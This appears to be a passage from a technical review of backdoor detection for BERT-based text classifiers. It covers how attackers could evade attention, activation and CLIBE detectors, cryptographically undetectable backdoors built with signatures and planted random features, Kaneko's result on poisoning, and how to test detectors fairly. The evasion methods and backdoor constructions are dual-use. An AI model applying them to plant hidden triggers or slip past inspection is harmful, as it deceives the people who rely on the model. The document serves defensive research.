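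Attention detectors assume that attention concentrates on the trigger, but an attacker can add a training penalty that keeps attention patterns close to those of a clean model. The nearest evidence comes from Lyu, whose attack makes some heads focus on the trigger. Even then, average attention to punctuation and to BERT's markers looked much the same in clean models and in models with a sentence-structure backdoor. This is weak evidence against AttenTD, which checks heads one by one, because averaging over many heads could easily hide a shift in a few.

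Activation filters rely on triggered texts producing unusual activations. An attacker can train the network to produce similar activations for triggered texts and ordinary texts from the target class. This doesn't conflict with the attack, which only requires a negative review with the trigger to resemble a positive one by the last layer. Earlier layers may be harder to disguise, since they still have to process the words of the negative review.

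CLIBE assumes that the backdoor generalises, so that one small change to the weights pushes almost any text towards the target label. An attacker can make the backdoor narrower, for example by limiting it to texts of one class. CLIBE still detected nearly all such backdoors when the trigger was a style, but it missed many when the trigger was a sentence structure.

Evading one detector may make a model easier for another to catch. For instance, aggressive training hides a trigger from a gradient search, but a vocabulary scan, which doesn't use gradients, would still find a single-token trigger. An attacker who expects several detectors has to evade them all with the same model.

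### Backdoors that nobody can detect

In theory, attackers have a stronger option, which is to plant a backdoor that can't be efficiently detected. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan. The paper proves, for two levels of access, that no efficient algorithm can tell a classifier with some backdoors of this kind from an honestly trained one.

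At the lower level, the inspector can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The result then applies to any classifier, including one built on BERT. Like most of modern cryptography, it assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

The construction uses digital signatures. A secret key creates signatures, and a public key checks them. The attacker adds a signature check that runs alongside the classifier. When one part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the check overrides the classifier's output. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key, so an inspector has practically no chance of finding an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. Most natural versions of this backdoor also survive retraining.

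No topic probe can therefore prove that a model is clean, however long its list. But this backdoor is undetectable only because triggered inputs almost never occur by chance. A name that people regularly write does not meet that condition, so the theorem does not apply to an attacker who relies on other people's texts to contain the trigger.

An inspector who can see inside the model may also find the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it from such an inspector, and in a standard BERT classifier it would appear as extra operations in the computation graph. They show that a network of about four layers can carry out some signature checks, but they do not prove that its weights would look normal.

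### The result for inspectors who see the weights

At the higher level of access, the inspector sees the whole network and its training data. Here the proofs cover only two simple kinds of network. The main one uses random Fourier features and computes

label = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where x is the input as a list of numbers. Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers and each bᵢ is a single random number. Both stay fixed, and training sets only the weights wᵢ.

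The attacker follows this procedure except when drawing the random numbers. The lists gᵢ look random, but for a secret list k, every product gᵢ · k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input therefore moves every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign.

For example, suppose a network has two cosines, 0.81 and −0.31, with weights 2 and 1. Their weighted sum is 1.31, so the label is positive. After the attacker adds k, the cosines become −0.81 and 0.31, so the sum is −1.31 and the label is negative.

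An inspector would have to tell the attacker's lists from truly random ones to detect the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which they assume no efficient algorithm can solve. They also describe a similar backdoor for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which turn negative numbers into zero). It relies on the assumption that nobody can efficiently find a faint pattern in a large table of random data. Unlike the signature backdoor, the cosine backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who compares a triggered input with the original can work out k.

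Neither proof applies to BERT, which is much deeper than the single-hidden-layer networks in the proofs. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) also notes that the hidden weights in the 2022 proofs come from a known random distribution, which gives "looks like a clean model" an exact meaning. The weights of a pre-trained network have no such known distribution. The attack also adds small amounts to the numbers in the input, which is impossible with tokens.

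The attacker in these proofs also controls the random numbers used in training, unlike an attacker who only poisons data. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by poisoning alone would probably be detectable. Their broadest claim, that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible, is right in the sense that no method can catch every backdoor a supplier could build. This does not rule out detecting the backdoors in published attacks on BERT, many of which detectors have found.

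If a supplier provides only computing power, a buyer can avoid the problem by choosing the random numbers and requiring a proof that the supplier followed the agreed training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues note that such proofs take much more computation than the training itself. The approach is also much harder to apply when the buyer depends on the supplier's expertise.

### Work since 2022

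Later work has removed some of these limits. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the result for visible weights to networks with many layers. Its backdoors are also undetectable in a stronger sense, since even unlimited computing power would not reliably distinguish the backdoored networks from honest ones. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also aims to bring cryptographic undetectability to modern networks. But a text classifier built on BERT differs from the networks in the 2022 proofs in more than depth. It also starts from public weights, which an inspector can compare with the classifier's weights.

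Earlier work from 2024 does cover language models. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for rewriting a program so that nobody can tell how it works. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes this technique as still impractical.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) asks whether an attacker could use data poisoning to plant a rule for recognising triggered texts that no defender could work out, even with many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary texts. Kaneko proves a result that favours defenders.

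The attacker's training procedure uses labelled examples to produce a model that follows the backdoor's rule, so a defender with as many examples can learn the rule by running the same procedure. The attacker cannot prevent this by choosing a rule that is too hard to learn, because the attacker's own training would then fail as well.

The defender's copy is as accurate as the attacker's backdoor. Suppose the backdoor misses 5% of triggered texts and wrongly responds to 1% of the others. If half of the texts contain the trigger, the defender's copy of the rule is wrong on

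0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 1% = 3%

of them. Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the text, the attacker and the defender both learned it as the number of examples grew. When the rule was a cryptographically hard one, neither did better than chance. Sentence-structure and style triggers showed the same match between attacker and defender.

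Kaneko's proof covers only attackers who pass the rule to the model through the labels of poisoned texts, so it does not contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attacker works through the random numbers or the network itself. The proof also requires the poisoned texts to be of the same kind as the texts that later activate the backdoor. It therefore does not cover the stealthier James Bond attack, in which the poisoned texts never mention the film.

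The result is also of limited use before a classifier goes into service. Kaneko distinguishes working out the rule from noticing that a backdoor exists, and the proof covers only working out the rule. In the proof, the defender has labelled examples of triggered texts, which an inspector normally doesn't have. A firm might collect such examples after an attack and use them to block further triggered texts.

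### What a fair test requires

In a fair test, developers fix the detector's method and thresholds before someone who knows both builds backdoored models to defeat it. TrojAI's contractors instead developed detectors for models that the test team had already designed, and the sealed test models resembled the published ones. This was a good test of whether detectors had memorised their training models, but a weaker test of how they would perform against an informed attacker. Reese and colleagues list adaptive triggers and cryptographic backdoors among the subjects for future research.

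To count as a successful evasion, a backdoor must escape detection and still be useful to the attacker. Each result should therefore include the attack success rate and the accuracy on ordinary texts. Testers should also include weak backdoors and report how weak they are.

Every unusual method used to train backdoored models should also be used to train some clean models. If the attacker trains for 200 epochs, some clean models should be trained for 200 epochs too. Otherwise, a detector could score well by flagging long training, and nobody would notice the false positives. The clean set should also include classifiers with strong natural biases about names, because a topic probe is most likely to flag these by mistake.

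Testers should report results separately for each dataset and type of trigger, because an average hid PICCOLO's failure on SST-2. They should not give the detector triggered texts unless a real inspector would have them. Reese and colleagues raise this concern about some defences, because attackers do not usually disclose their triggers.

Finally, the test needs enough models. A detector that catches all 12 backdoored models in a group could still miss up to 22% of such models, at 95% confidence. Catching all of 40 lowers that limit to 7%, and catching all of about 300 lowers it to 1%. These limits apply only to the kind of attack tested, and an attacker can use a different kind.
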